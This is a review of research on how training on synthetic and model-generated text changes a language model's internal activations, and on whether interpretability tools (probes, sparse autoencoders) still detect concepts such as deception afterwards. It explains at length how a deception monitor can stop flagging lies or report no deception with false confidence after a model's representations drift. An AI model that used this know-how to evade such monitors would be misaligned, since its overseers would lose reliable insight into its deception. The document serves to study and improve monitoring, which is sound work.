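# How training on synthetic data changes a language model's internal representations, and whether interpretability tools still work

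## What synthetic training data is, and how tools read a model's internals

A large language model is a neural network trained on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text. Developers now use other models to write or rewrite a large part of it, producing what is called synthetic data. Over the same period, researchers have built interpretability tools, which use the numbers a model computes while it runs to estimate what it is representing, such as that a passage is in French, that a statement is false, or that a request is harmful. Some developers want to use these tools as safety monitors because a model's internal state may contain evidence of deception that doesn't appear in its answers.

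A team might fit an interpretability tool to its current model, such as a classifier that flags deceptive statements. Some months later, the team replaces that model with one trained largely on text from other models. The old classifier still runs, but the team has to decide whether to trust its output, refit it or discard it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool from before the new training still works afterwards and, if not, whether adapting it makes it useful again. Few other studies test this so directly, so most of the evidence has to come from work with other aims.

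### Kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data here means training text that a model or a program generated or rewrote. It varies widely in how closely it is based on text a person wrote.

Rephrasing stays closest to the source text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA ran five rewriting prompts over web pages of medium-to-good quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) illustrates rephrasing with the fact that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and that it stayed the capital until 1918. One rewrite has a riverboat guide state the fact, another presents it in the style of an old chronicle, and a third turns it into a question and answer. The fact stays the same while the register and surrounding words change. Length can change too. The rephrased documents in *Data-efficient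 pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the web corpus.

Generated textbooks and stories go further, since they aren't based on any single human document. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrieved passages for each of about 15,000 disciplines and grouped them by topic. One model then planned a table of contents, and another wrote the sections from the retrieved material. This produced 686,000 books and 32 billion tokens, in versions for four audiences and four styles. The earlier work they cite includes TinyStories, a corpus of model-written stories in a small child's vocabulary.

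A developer can also train a model on a teacher model's answers. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had two open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, solve about 250 million mathematics problems and write out their reasoning. Each training document contains the problem, followed by the reasoning and the answer. The team did not check the solutions against reference answers, arguing that a wrong step mislabels a few tokens among thousands of good ones. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), Qin, Dong and colleagues had models write the questions as well, partly by recombining concepts from several web pages.

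A model can also train on its own output, without a teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, found pairs of related documents in a pretraining corpus, trained the model to write one document in a pair given the other, and used it to generate new documents for training alongside the originals. Gupte and colleagues study self-consuming training, in which each generation of a model learns only from text that the previous generation wrote. Repeating this can lead to model collapse, in which the model loses rare content and later declines in quality.

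Synthetic document finetuning has the narrower purpose of making a model believe a chosen claim. A researcher picks a claim, for instance that a certain bridge opened in 1931, and has a model write encyclopedia entries, news items and forum posts that all assume it is true. The researcher then finetunes a model on these documents. Ordinary pretraining recipes include loosely related data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists synthetic datasets for factual recall and moral scenarios, but these are meant to improve the model's abilities, not to instill a particular belief.

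In the most extreme form of synthetic data, a program writes text that need not mean anything. For example, a model can learn nesting from long strings of correctly matched brackets, but nothing about the world. *K2-Horizon* uses a milder form. It adds questions to web pages, such as how often the letter g occurs in the text above, along with answers that a program computed.

An experiment on one of these practices provides little evidence about the others. For example, there is no reason to expect the same internal changes from training a model on the Saint Petersburg fact in six styles as from five generations of training each model only on its predecessor's output.

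Filtering is a separate intervention because it changes only which human-written text the model sees and how often. Models do much of the filtering, though. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a large model labelled several hundred thousand documents for factual content, and the team trained two smaller classifiers on those labels. The classifiers scored about equally well but ranked documents quite differently, and the smaller one rejected valuable pages. The team also used a search engine to find web pages that answered its benchmark questions. Of those pages, 35% were in the training corpus, filters had removed another 24%, and the rest had never been in the raw collection. Comparing "natural" with "synthetic" text therefore often means comparing two filters as well.

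Generated text also tends to repeat the same phrases and patterns. Of the raw programming tasks for *K2-Horizon*, 73% ended by wishing the reader good luck before the team removed the phrase. The Yandex team found that generated answers to questions about a person's age nearly always added a birth date. It warns that a model may learn to treat the date as required, or may give a birth year instead of an age when the person is dead. How repetitive the text is depends on the pipeline. The K2 Team measured repetitiveness by how well the text compresses. Text from an early version of one pipeline compressed far too well, while text from the final version, which draws on retrieved documents and varies the prompts at random, came close to the trend for natural web text and code.

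### How much of the training text is synthetic

*K2-Horizon* reports using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of its six models trained on 22 trillion tokens in total, so a little under half of their data was synthetic. Worked solutions with explicit reasoning make up nearly 17% of the corpus. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. If all of these tokens were used, they made up roughly two fifths of the 20-trillion-token training mix. The models in *It's All Training* (2026), which have up to 13 billion parameters, trained only on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

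Other figures don't give the synthetic share directly. *Motif 3* (2026) draws about 70% of its 12.5 trillion tokens from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which mixes real pages with rewritten ones, so 70% is not the synthetic share. The K2 Team's "web" category also mixes real and synthetic text, because it includes selected Nemotron web sets that are about three quarters synthetic. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the model trains on the synthetic tiers of the corpus several times and leaves out the large medium-quality pools, so the synthetic share of its training data is larger than that of the corpus on disk.

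The amount of synthetic data used to train the leading closed models is harder to determine. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Fable 5, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text as part of a corpus of more than 10 trillion text tokens. Neither statement gives the amount of synthetic data.

Experiments have found different best shares of synthetic text in the training data, probably because they use different kinds of synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the share from 10% to 90% in runs of 21 billion tokens and found that benchmark scores leveled off between 60% and 80%. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), where the model wrote its own documents, the best share was about 12.5% for a model of 3 billion parameters and 25% for one of 6 billion.

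All of this concerns performance, which is a poor guide to a model's internals. In a small test, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained three copies of one checkpoint on 10 billion tokens each, using real web text, synthetic rewrites or both as the natural-language part of the data. Their benchmark averages were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439. Models with such similar scores can still store information differently, and a tool that reads their internals would encounter that difference even though the benchmark doesn't show it.

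### What the tools read

A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text in layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation; in the largest *K2-Horizon* model the list has 6,144 entries and there are 61 layers. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each of them reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's step, leaving out normalisation, as

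$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where the attention term brings in information from other tokens and the MLP term transforms what is at the current one. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can remain readable much later.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. If $\phi$ is the direction for "this text is in French" and $h$ is the activation at a token, the product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the model represents French at that token. Barez and colleagues require more than correlation to call something a feature. Changing it should also change the associated behaviour. They treat directions as a useful approximation, since some concepts have curved or more complex representations.

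Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and in large models it remains a hypothesis. In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers, and three features have directions 120 degrees apart: deception along (1, 0), legal text along (−0.5, 0.87) and fiction along (−0.5, −0.87). A deceptive statement at strength 3 gives the activation (3, 0), which scores 3 along the deception direction and −1.5 along each of the others. This overlap is harmless as long as few features are active at once. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they can keep their feature directions much closer to perpendicular.

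A linear probe is the simplest tool. A researcher collects activations $h$ for labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the dishonest ones. In the toy model, $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$ work. The deceptive activation (3, 0) scores 2, so the probe flags it. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it.

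Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, need no labels. An encoder turns each activation into a long list of mostly zero values, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as the one that sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary of directions. In the classic version, training minimises

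$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalises activity so that only a few latents are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. In the toy model, an SAE whose three latents match the three features encodes (3, 0) as (3, 0, 0) and reconstructs the original vector exactly. Researchers then name each latent by looking at the passages that activate it most.

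SAEs have faults even without synthetic training data. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short", because a latent specific to that word has absorbed part of its direction. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. An unstable latent alone is therefore not evidence that synthetic data has had any effect.

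A steering vector changes the activations that a probe only reads. Researchers commonly build one by subtracting the average activation on honest statements from the average on dishonest ones, then add or subtract the difference while the model runs. In the toy model, subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 0) gives (0, 0), which has no deception component. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a real model more or less likely to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model's representation of refusal may involve more than such a direction.

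### Two sources of mismatch

Each of these tools depends on both the text that trained the model and the text a researcher ran through the model to fit the tool, and either can cause problems.

Suppose the toy model's successor, after training on generated text, stores deception along (0, 1). Because the model has changed, the same lie now produces (0, 3), which the old probe scores at −1 and does not flag.

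A probe on the original model can also miss a lie if the researcher fitted it on short, plain lies written by people and then applied it to a lie inside a long piece of model-written fiction. With deception at strength 3 and fiction at strength 5, the activation is (0.5, −4.33) and the score is −0.5, so the probe misses the lie. The model hasn't changed, but the fitting text contained no examples from this region of activation space.

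A tool that fails because the model changed needs refitting on the new model's activations, while one that fails because of a gap in its fitting text needs broader examples, which would have helped with the old model too. To tell the causes apart, a researcher can run both models on the same text, and then run one model on both natural and generated text. If a study changes the model and the text together, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure.

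Further training on any text also changes a model's activations. Gupte and colleagues therefore compare each model trained on generated text with a matched control, a copy trained on fresh human text for the same number of tokens and steps. They also test each SAE twice, once frozen and once after further fitting to the new model. If the refitted SAE does as well on the model trained on synthetic text as on the control, the frozen SAE did worse because it was still fitted to the earlier model. If a gap remains, training on synthetic text has changed the representation in a way that refitting the SAE does not undo.

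### Three ways a tool can fail

A tool may stop fitting the activations. The earlier toy SAE reconstructs the successor's activation (0, 3) as (−1.3, 2.25), losing a quarter of the squared length. This kind of failure is the easiest to catch because computing reconstruction error requires no labelled examples. A monitor for harmful intent would be working from a degraded copy of the activation, which may lack the information it needs. A team that tracks the error will at least know that it should refit the tool.

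An SAE can also have low reconstruction error even when its individual latents no longer isolate concepts. For example, deception might show up as mild activity in forty latents, each of which also responds to other things. A probe over all the latents would still find it, but the SAE would have lost sparse localization, the concentration of a concept in a few latents. This matters because people often use an SAE by watching a handful of named latents. An auditor who watches the one labelled "deception" would miss cases or get too many false alarms, and suppressing that latent would disturb unrelated behaviour.

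The most worrying failure is a confident reading whose meaning has changed. When the toy SAE is given the successor's lie, for example, one latent activates strongly, but its label is "legal text". The SAE's poor reconstruction would at least raise suspicion, whereas a probe gives no such warning. If the deceptive characters in a generated corpus all used the same stock phrasing, a model trained on it might store the phrasing and the deception along nearly the same direction, and a probe for deception would respond to the phrasing. It would then flag harmless text in that style and miss lies told in other words, with high confidence in both cases. Detecting this requires fresh labelled examples from the new model, or interventions that test whether the direction still affects deceptive behaviour. Labelled examples of real deception are scarce, and operators may relax their other checks if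 a monitor wrongly reports no deception.

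## Theory: why a change of training data can make a fixed tool fail

Most mathematical work on training with generated text is about model collapse. It describes how a model's output drifts away from human text over repeated rounds of training, and when that drift stays within limits. In a separate and much smaller piece of theory, Gupte and colleagues start from activations that have already shifted and derive how much worse a previously fitted tool performs, but no theorem yet connects this result to the work on model collapse.

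### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus of a million words. A model that matches the corpus exactly gives that word a probability of one in a million, and then generates a new corpus of the same length. The word occurs once there on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur, a 37% chance that it occurs once, and a 26% chance that it occurs two or more times. If it doesn't occur, the next model gives it zero probability, and no later generation can bring it back. If it occurs twice, the next model doubles its probability.

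Each occurrence has its own independent line of descendants, so the chance $q_k$ that a word with one occurrence has vanished after $k$ rounds follows a simple recursion:

$$q_k = e^{\,q_{k-1}-1}, \qquad q_0 = 0$$

This gives a word that occurs once a 37% chance of vanishing within one round, 73% within five and 84% within ten. A word that occurs ten times vanishes only if the copies descended from all ten occurrences die out, which has a probability of 4% within five rounds and 18% within ten. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. They conclude that frequent words and phrases may survive a very large number of rounds. But an auditor may care most about behaviour that ordinary text seldom describes, and the words for it are likely to be forgotten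 sooner.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, followed a whole vocabulary in this way. They fix one context, meaning the preceding tokens, and look at a model's probabilities $p_i$ for the next token. Each generation learns only from $n$ samples that the last one drew in that context. Let $S_m$ be the expected value of $\sum_i p_i^2$ at generation $m$, which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Then

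$$S_m = 1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^m (1-S_0)$$

With 100 samples and a starting value of 0.1, $S_m$ reaches 0.55 after 69 generations and keeps rising towards 1. Eventually only one token is left, and the probability that it is token $i$ is $p_i$, its original share. A token with a share of one in a thousand therefore disappears in 99.9% of runs and is the only one left in the rest. The number $n$ counts samples for one context, so it can be small for an unusual context even when the corpus is huge.

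The same thing happens to continuous quantities. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) repeatedly estimated the variance of a normal distribution, each time from $n$ samples drawn from the previously estimated distribution. The variance shrinks to zero in almost every run, but the average squared error grows without limit because the variance becomes extremely large in a few runs. Using more samples per round slows this down. When the task is to estimate the mean, doubling the sample size every round keeps the final squared error at twice that of the first model. In general, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the error bounded.

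These results isolate the error from finite samples. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list two other kinds of error, which come from what a model can express and how well training fits it. They also note that sampling at low temperature, which favours likely tokens, removes rare content from the generated corpus before the next model sees it. But a neural network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice rare content fades gradually rather than vanishing all at once.

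### Keeping the real data

All of this assumes that each generation's text replaces what came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old. They compared the two practices in linear regression, where each model labels the data for the next. If the first model has test error $E_1$, then after $t$ models

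$$E_{\text{replace}} = t\,E_1, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{t^2}\right)E_1 \le \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

After ten models, replacing the data gives ten times the original error, while accumulating it gives 1.55 times. Accumulating gives less error because the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the pool at that point, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and the sum of these terms is finite. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression.

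Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Test loss rose when they replaced the original data with synthetic data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated synthetic data alongside the original. Replacing the original with ever larger synthetic sets only slowed the damage, so the original text matters, not just the amount of data. The original text, the TinyStories corpus, was itself model-written. In image models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

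Keeping the original data in the training set is not enough by itself to prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training. They show that under standard smoothness assumptions, the error stays small even as the share of real data in an accumulating training pool goes to zero, provided the number of samples per round grows slowly with the number of rounds. But they also construct families of distributions in which the first model is excellent and the second fails with constant probability, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

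Web data brings in some new human text each round, mixed with generated text that isn't labelled as such. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding collapse in this case when the data are normally distributed. For each round, the real share of the new batch is multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed real share above zero is therefore enough. If batches have constant size, a real share that shrinks like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the round number, is also enough, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ is not.

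Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If $\alpha$ is the generated share of each batch and $N$ is the size of the pool, the squared error of the mean falls like $1/N$ when $\alpha$ is below one half, as it would with purely real data. Above one half, it falls like $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data at $\alpha = 0.9$, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at $\alpha = 0.99$. An image generator that Turgeman and Tirer trained repeatedly showed a similar ordering across generated shares. At high shares, however, it eventually stopped improving, which the theorem does not predict.

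Some of the disagreement in this literature is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without bound, while *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses it for error that stops falling as the dataset grows. In the latter paper's linear model, if a share $p_2$ of the data is synthetic with a quality defect of size $c^2$, the test error stays above a floor of order $p_2^2c^2$, however large the dataset. Both results can hold at once, since a model can stay usable indefinitely without ever becoming as good as real data would have made it.

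Developers also often train on another model's text, and the theory is more favourable in this case. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a network, with arrows showing which models learn from which. A model collapses if it receives data from models that have no path back to a stable source. A teacher that no longer changes counts as a stable source, so a student trained only on its output avoids runaway error, though it inherits the teacher's mistakes. Training on rephrased web pages and worked solutions from a fixed teacher is closer to this case than to training a model on its own output for many generations.

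### From outputs to activations

These theorems are about outputs and parameters. They imply little about activations, which some of the models don't have. For example, the model that Seddik and colleagues use has a separate entry for each context instead of computing a representation of it as a transformer would, so it contains nothing that a probe could read.

We also cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether an old tool still works. In a network with two linear layers, we can rotate the activations after the first layer by 30 degrees and change the second layer's weights to undo the rotation. The output stays the same for every input, but a probe trained before the rotation now reads the wrong direction. A tool can therefore fail on a model that has not collapsed. It also seems possible for a tool to keep working after some collapse, because the output might lose rare words while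 the directions for common concepts hardly move.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained successive generators of small clothing pictures on mixtures of real and generated images, and perturbed some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had pushed other items across the classifier's boundary, so that they were labelled as bags, and had scattered the typical bags. Counting how often a concept appears would have missed this change. If something similar happened with text, a label such as "deceptive" could stay equally common while the examples it covered changed, and a probe fitted on the old typical examples might then perform badly.

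### The cost of a stale dictionary

To study the activations themselves, Gupte and colleagues replace the SAE with something simpler, a linear autoencoder. It keeps $k$ perpendicular directions of the activation space and discards the others. Let $W$ hold the kept directions as columns, so that $P = WW^\top$ projects an activation $h$ onto them. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, after subtracting their mean. The average reconstruction error is then the variance in the discarded directions:

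$$\mathcal{L}(P;\Sigma) = \mathbb{E}\|h-Ph\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma]$$

The best choice is to keep the $k$ directions with the most variance, as in principal component analysis.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with variances 4 and 1, and the autoencoder keeps only one direction. It keeps the direction with variance 4, so it explains 4/5, or 80%, of the total variance and has an error of 1. New training then rotates the activations by 30 degrees without changing the two variances. A refitted autoencoder would again explain 80%. The old one still projects onto the old direction, where the variance is now $4\cos^2 30° + 1\sin^2 30° = 3.25$, so it explains 65% and its error rises to 1.75.

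The extra 0.75 is the staleness penalty, the price of using the old projection $P^{(0)}$ in place of the best current one $P^{(t)}$:

$$S(t) = \operatorname{tr}\left[(P^{(t)}-P^{(0)})\,\Sigma^{(t)}\right] \ge 0$$

In more dimensions, the rotation is described by the principal angles $\Theta$ between the old and new subspaces, with one angle for each kept direction. If $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the new variances along the principal directions, then

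$$(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})\,\|\sin\Theta\|^2 \;\le\; S(t) \;\le\; (\lambda_1-\lambda_d)\,\|\sin\Theta\|^2$$

where $\|\sin\Theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared sines. In the example both factors are $4-1=3$, so the bounds meet and the penalty is exactly $3\sin^2 30° = 0.75$. Because the sine is squared, small rotations cost very little. At 5 degrees the old autoencoder still explains 79.5%, and at 90 degrees only 20%.

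A given change in the data turns the subspace further when the smallest variance inside it is close to the largest variance outside it. Suppose the new training adds a covariance of 0.5 between the two coordinates. If their variances are 4 and 1, the main direction turns by about 9 degrees and the penalty is 0.08. If they are 4 and 3.8, it turns by about 39 degrees and the penalty is 0.41. A tool that keeps only one of two directions with nearly equal variance is therefore sensitive to such changes.

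If only the scale changes and both variances double, the raw error doubles too, but the old directions are still the best ones, so the penalty is zero. A change of scale can still make a fixed threshold fail. Suppose a normally distributed coordinate has variance 4 and a latent turns on whenever the coordinate's absolute value exceeds 4. The latent is on for about 5% of tokens. If the variance rises to 9, it is on for about 18%, even though the directions have not rotated. A monitor with this threshold would raise many more alarms.

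A matched control separates the penalty due to generated text from the penalty that continued training on human text would also cause. Suppose training on human text rotates the example by 10 degrees and training on generated text rotates it by 30. The old autoencoder's error is 1.09 on the control and 1.75 on the other model, a gap of 0.66. After refitting, both errors are 1 and the gap is gone. In general, refitting shrinks the gap by the difference between the two staleness penalties. A closed gap means only that the two models' activations are equally easy to reconstruct, and they may still be arranged quite differently.

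The text used for refitting also shapes $\Sigma$. Suppose a concept is active at strength 10 on 5% of tokens and absent otherwise. Its variance is 4.75, so an autoencoder with room for one direction keeps it over another direction with variance 2. If the concept occurs on only 1% of the tokens used for refitting, its variance is 0.99, and the refitted autoencoder drops it. This lowers the reconstruction error on that text from 2 to 0.99. A team that refits on text generated by its own model, after that model has lost rare content, could therefore lose the concept and see its main quality measure improve.

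Gupte and colleagues use a stylised model to show one way that recursion itself could cause the rotation. In the model, each generation re-estimates a covariance from a finite sample. Sampling error differs from direction to direction, so it can turn the principal directions, whereas adding equal noise in every direction would not. These errors can accumulate over generations. Gupte and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that language models drift for this reason.

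### Why a good reconstruction can hide a scattered concept

Refitting removes the penalty in the linear model, but this does not make individual latents useful again. The reconstruction depends only on which subspace the autoencoder keeps. It does not depend on the axes within that subspace. If $Q$ is any rotation of the axes and $W' = WQ$, then

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, while the latents change from $z$ to $z' = Q^\top z$.

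For a concrete case, let $z = (c, n)$, where $c$ is $+1$ if a statement is deceptive and $-1$ if it is honest, with both equally common, and $n$ is unrelated noise from a standard normal distribution. The sign of the first latent identifies deception with 100% accuracy. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the latents are

$$z'_1 = \frac{c+n}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{n-c}{\sqrt2}$$

The sign of $z'_1$ now classifies a statement correctly only when the noise does not outweigh the concept. For a deceptive statement this means $n > -1$, which has a probability of about 84%, and by symmetry the probability is the same for an honest one. The second latent is equally accurate with its sign reversed. A probe on both latents is still right every time because it can compute $z'_1 - z'_2 = \sqrt2\,c$, in which the noise cancels.

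Smaller rotations do less harm, and at 30 degrees the better latent is still right about 96% of the time. Stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 3, lowers the accuracy after a 45-degree rotation to about 63%. So a concept can become hard to find in single latents because something else in the same subspace is strong, even though the model represents the concept as clearly as before.

The rotation also degrades interventions. Before it, setting the first latent to zero removes deception and nothing else. Afterwards, setting $z'_1$ to zero leaves $z'_2$, which still predicts deception with 84% accuracy, and also disturbs the unrelated quantity $n$. An auditor who took $z'_1$ for "the deception latent" would overestimate how much switching it off reduces deception.

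A real SAE has a sparsity penalty, which the linear model lacks, so some choices of axes are better than others. The penalty often helps separate concepts, because mixing a concept that is absent from most tokens with another feature raises total activity, and so raises the penalty. But in the example above, where $c$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, the rotation lowers the average total activity $|z_1|+|z_2|$ from about 1.80 to 1.65, so the penalty is lower for the mixed latents. Whether an SAE isolates a concept therefore depends on how often the concept is active. The mix of training text may also affect how strongly the model entangles the concept with others.

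A more basic difference between the linear analysis and real SAEs is that an SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, and its directions normally span the whole space. A linear autoencoder whose directions span the space would discard nothing, so its staleness penalty would be zero. A real SAE makes errors because it can use only a few latents at a time and its encoder is nonlinear. The numerical bounds on $S(t)$ therefore do not apply to real SAEs, although an SAE plausibly also does worse when common activations no longer lie close to combinations of a few of its old directions.

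The rotation argument proves that sparse localization can be lost while reconstruction stays perfect, but not that it will be lost. Refitting usually starts from the old dictionary, which may keep many latents close to where they were. The theory also does not predict how far generated text will rotate the activations, or in which layers. Gupte and colleagues measured that in an experiment over five generations.

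## Recursive training experiments: sparse autoencoders on models trained on their own output

Gupte and colleagues experimented on Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, both open models. They took SAEs fitted to the original models and tested these SAEs again after each of five generations of training on the models' own output.

### The two lineages

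Gupte and colleagues used a small dataset for each generation. They sampled about 5.1 million tokens from the current model, packed them into 10,000 blocks of 512, and produced the next generation with one pass of further training on those blocks. Each sample started from only a start-of-document marker, so the topics came from the model rather than from a prompt. They sampled at temperature 1 and did not cut off unlikely tokens, so the sampling settings did not remove rare words.

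The matched control instead trained on 10,000 new blocks per generation from the Pile, a large public corpus of mostly human-written text. Pythia had already trained on the Pile, so the text may not have been new to that model.

To measure how much the models had deteriorated, the researchers computed perplexity on human text that neither lineage had trained on during the experiment. A model with a perplexity of 30 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had 30 equally likely options. By generation 5, the synthetic lineage's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The synthetic Pythia model therefore typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability that its control did.

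Gemma's control improved with further training, but Pythia's got worse, with perplexity rising from 23.2 to about 30 before levelling off. Since the Pythia control was trained on text from its own pretraining corpus, the training settings probably did some harm by themselves. Without the control, that harm, about a quarter of the total rise in log-perplexity, would have looked like an effect of synthetic text.

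### Frozen and refitted SAEs

Gupte and colleagues define "damage" as how much worse an SAE scores on a synthetic-lineage model than on the control of the same generation. Zero damage means the SAE scores equally well on both models, and negative damage means it scores better on the synthetic-lineage model. They measure damage for both the frozen and the finetuned SAE.

The basic scores are the reconstruction error, the share of variance explained and the average number of latents active per token. The last one matters because an SAE that activates many more latents than before is harder to interpret, even if it reconstructs well. All models process the same passages of human-written web text, so a difference in fit between the lineages must come from the models, not from a gap in the text used to fit the SAE.

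At layer 8 of Pythia, the frozen SAE fitted worse with each generation on all three scores, with the widest dictionary declining most. The decline was similar for three SAE designs: BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of tokens; JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Finetuning removed most of the damage to reconstruction, but some extra active latents remained, especially with JumpReLU.

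The damage depended strongly on depth in Gemma, which has 26 layers. At layer 5, the frozen SAE stayed about as good as on the control. At layer 12 a moderate gap developed, and at layer 19 the gap was large and kept growing. Finetuning the SAE nearly closed the reconstruction gap at all three layers.

Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly track tokens and grammar, which human and generated text share, while later layers represent meaning and context, which may narrow when a model trains on its own text. They did not test this explanation. Because changes add up along the residual stream, a similar change in every layer could also produce drift that grows with depth.

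The effect on Gemma's perplexity may have been weaker because its weights moved less. Gemma trained at a lower learning rate, and in a number format with so little precision that very small weight updates can round to zero. The weaker effect therefore does not show that larger models resist drift better.

### Whether single latents still isolate concepts

Individual latents can stop being useful even when reconstruction is good, as in the rotation argument. Gupte and colleagues therefore test the latents with sparse probing. For a task such as deciding whether a passage is in French, they average each latent's activity over the passage and select the latent whose average differs most between French passages and others. They train a probe on that latent alone, then repeat the process with two latents, five latents and all of them. The 35 tasks cover professions, product categories, sentiment,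 human languages, programming languages and news topics.

In Pythia, probes on a few latents did progressively worse than on the control, and the gap was largest with a single latent. Finetuning the SAE did not fix this. Probes on all the latents showed little or no damage, whether or not the SAE had been finetuned. The rotation example showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence that nothing was lost than it seems, because the tasks are fairly easy and a probe with thousands of inputs can often recover an answer from information spread across many latents.

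Gemma showed a different pattern. With the frozen SAE, localization fell most clearly at layer 12, and finetuning recovered much of the loss. Localization was stable at layer 5 and fluctuated without a consistent trend at layer 19, even though the frozen SAE fitted layer 19 worst. Reconstruction error therefore predicted localization poorly in both models. The refitted Pythia SAE reconstructed well but had lost localization, while the frozen Gemma SAE reconstructed layer 19 badly without a consistent loss of localization.

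Sparse probing can also miss changes that would matter to an auditor, because it selects the best latents afresh for every model. If the concept "French" moved from latent 4,312 to latent 97, the probe would switch to latent 97 and its accuracy might not fall. An auditor still watching latent 4,312 would miss the concept. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether labels written for the original SAE remain correct, before or after finetuning.

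The loss of localization may not matter much to a team that only needs a classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on selected SAE latents with probes on the model's ordinary activations, using 113 datasets. Probes on more latents did better, but adding SAE probes to the available methods did not improve average performance, even when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. A team with labelled examples could therefore fit an ordinary probe to the new model without using an SAE. It would still need the SAE, or something like it, to look for concepts it had no labels for.

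### Tests that switch latents off

Sparse probing only reads the latents. Gupte and colleagues also ran two tests that set some of them to zero.

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, begins with a deliberately misleading dataset in which, say, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. A probe trained on it to tell professors from nurses will partly rely on gender. The researchers find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe and switch them off. Then they test the misled probe on balanced data without retraining it. The score is

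$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

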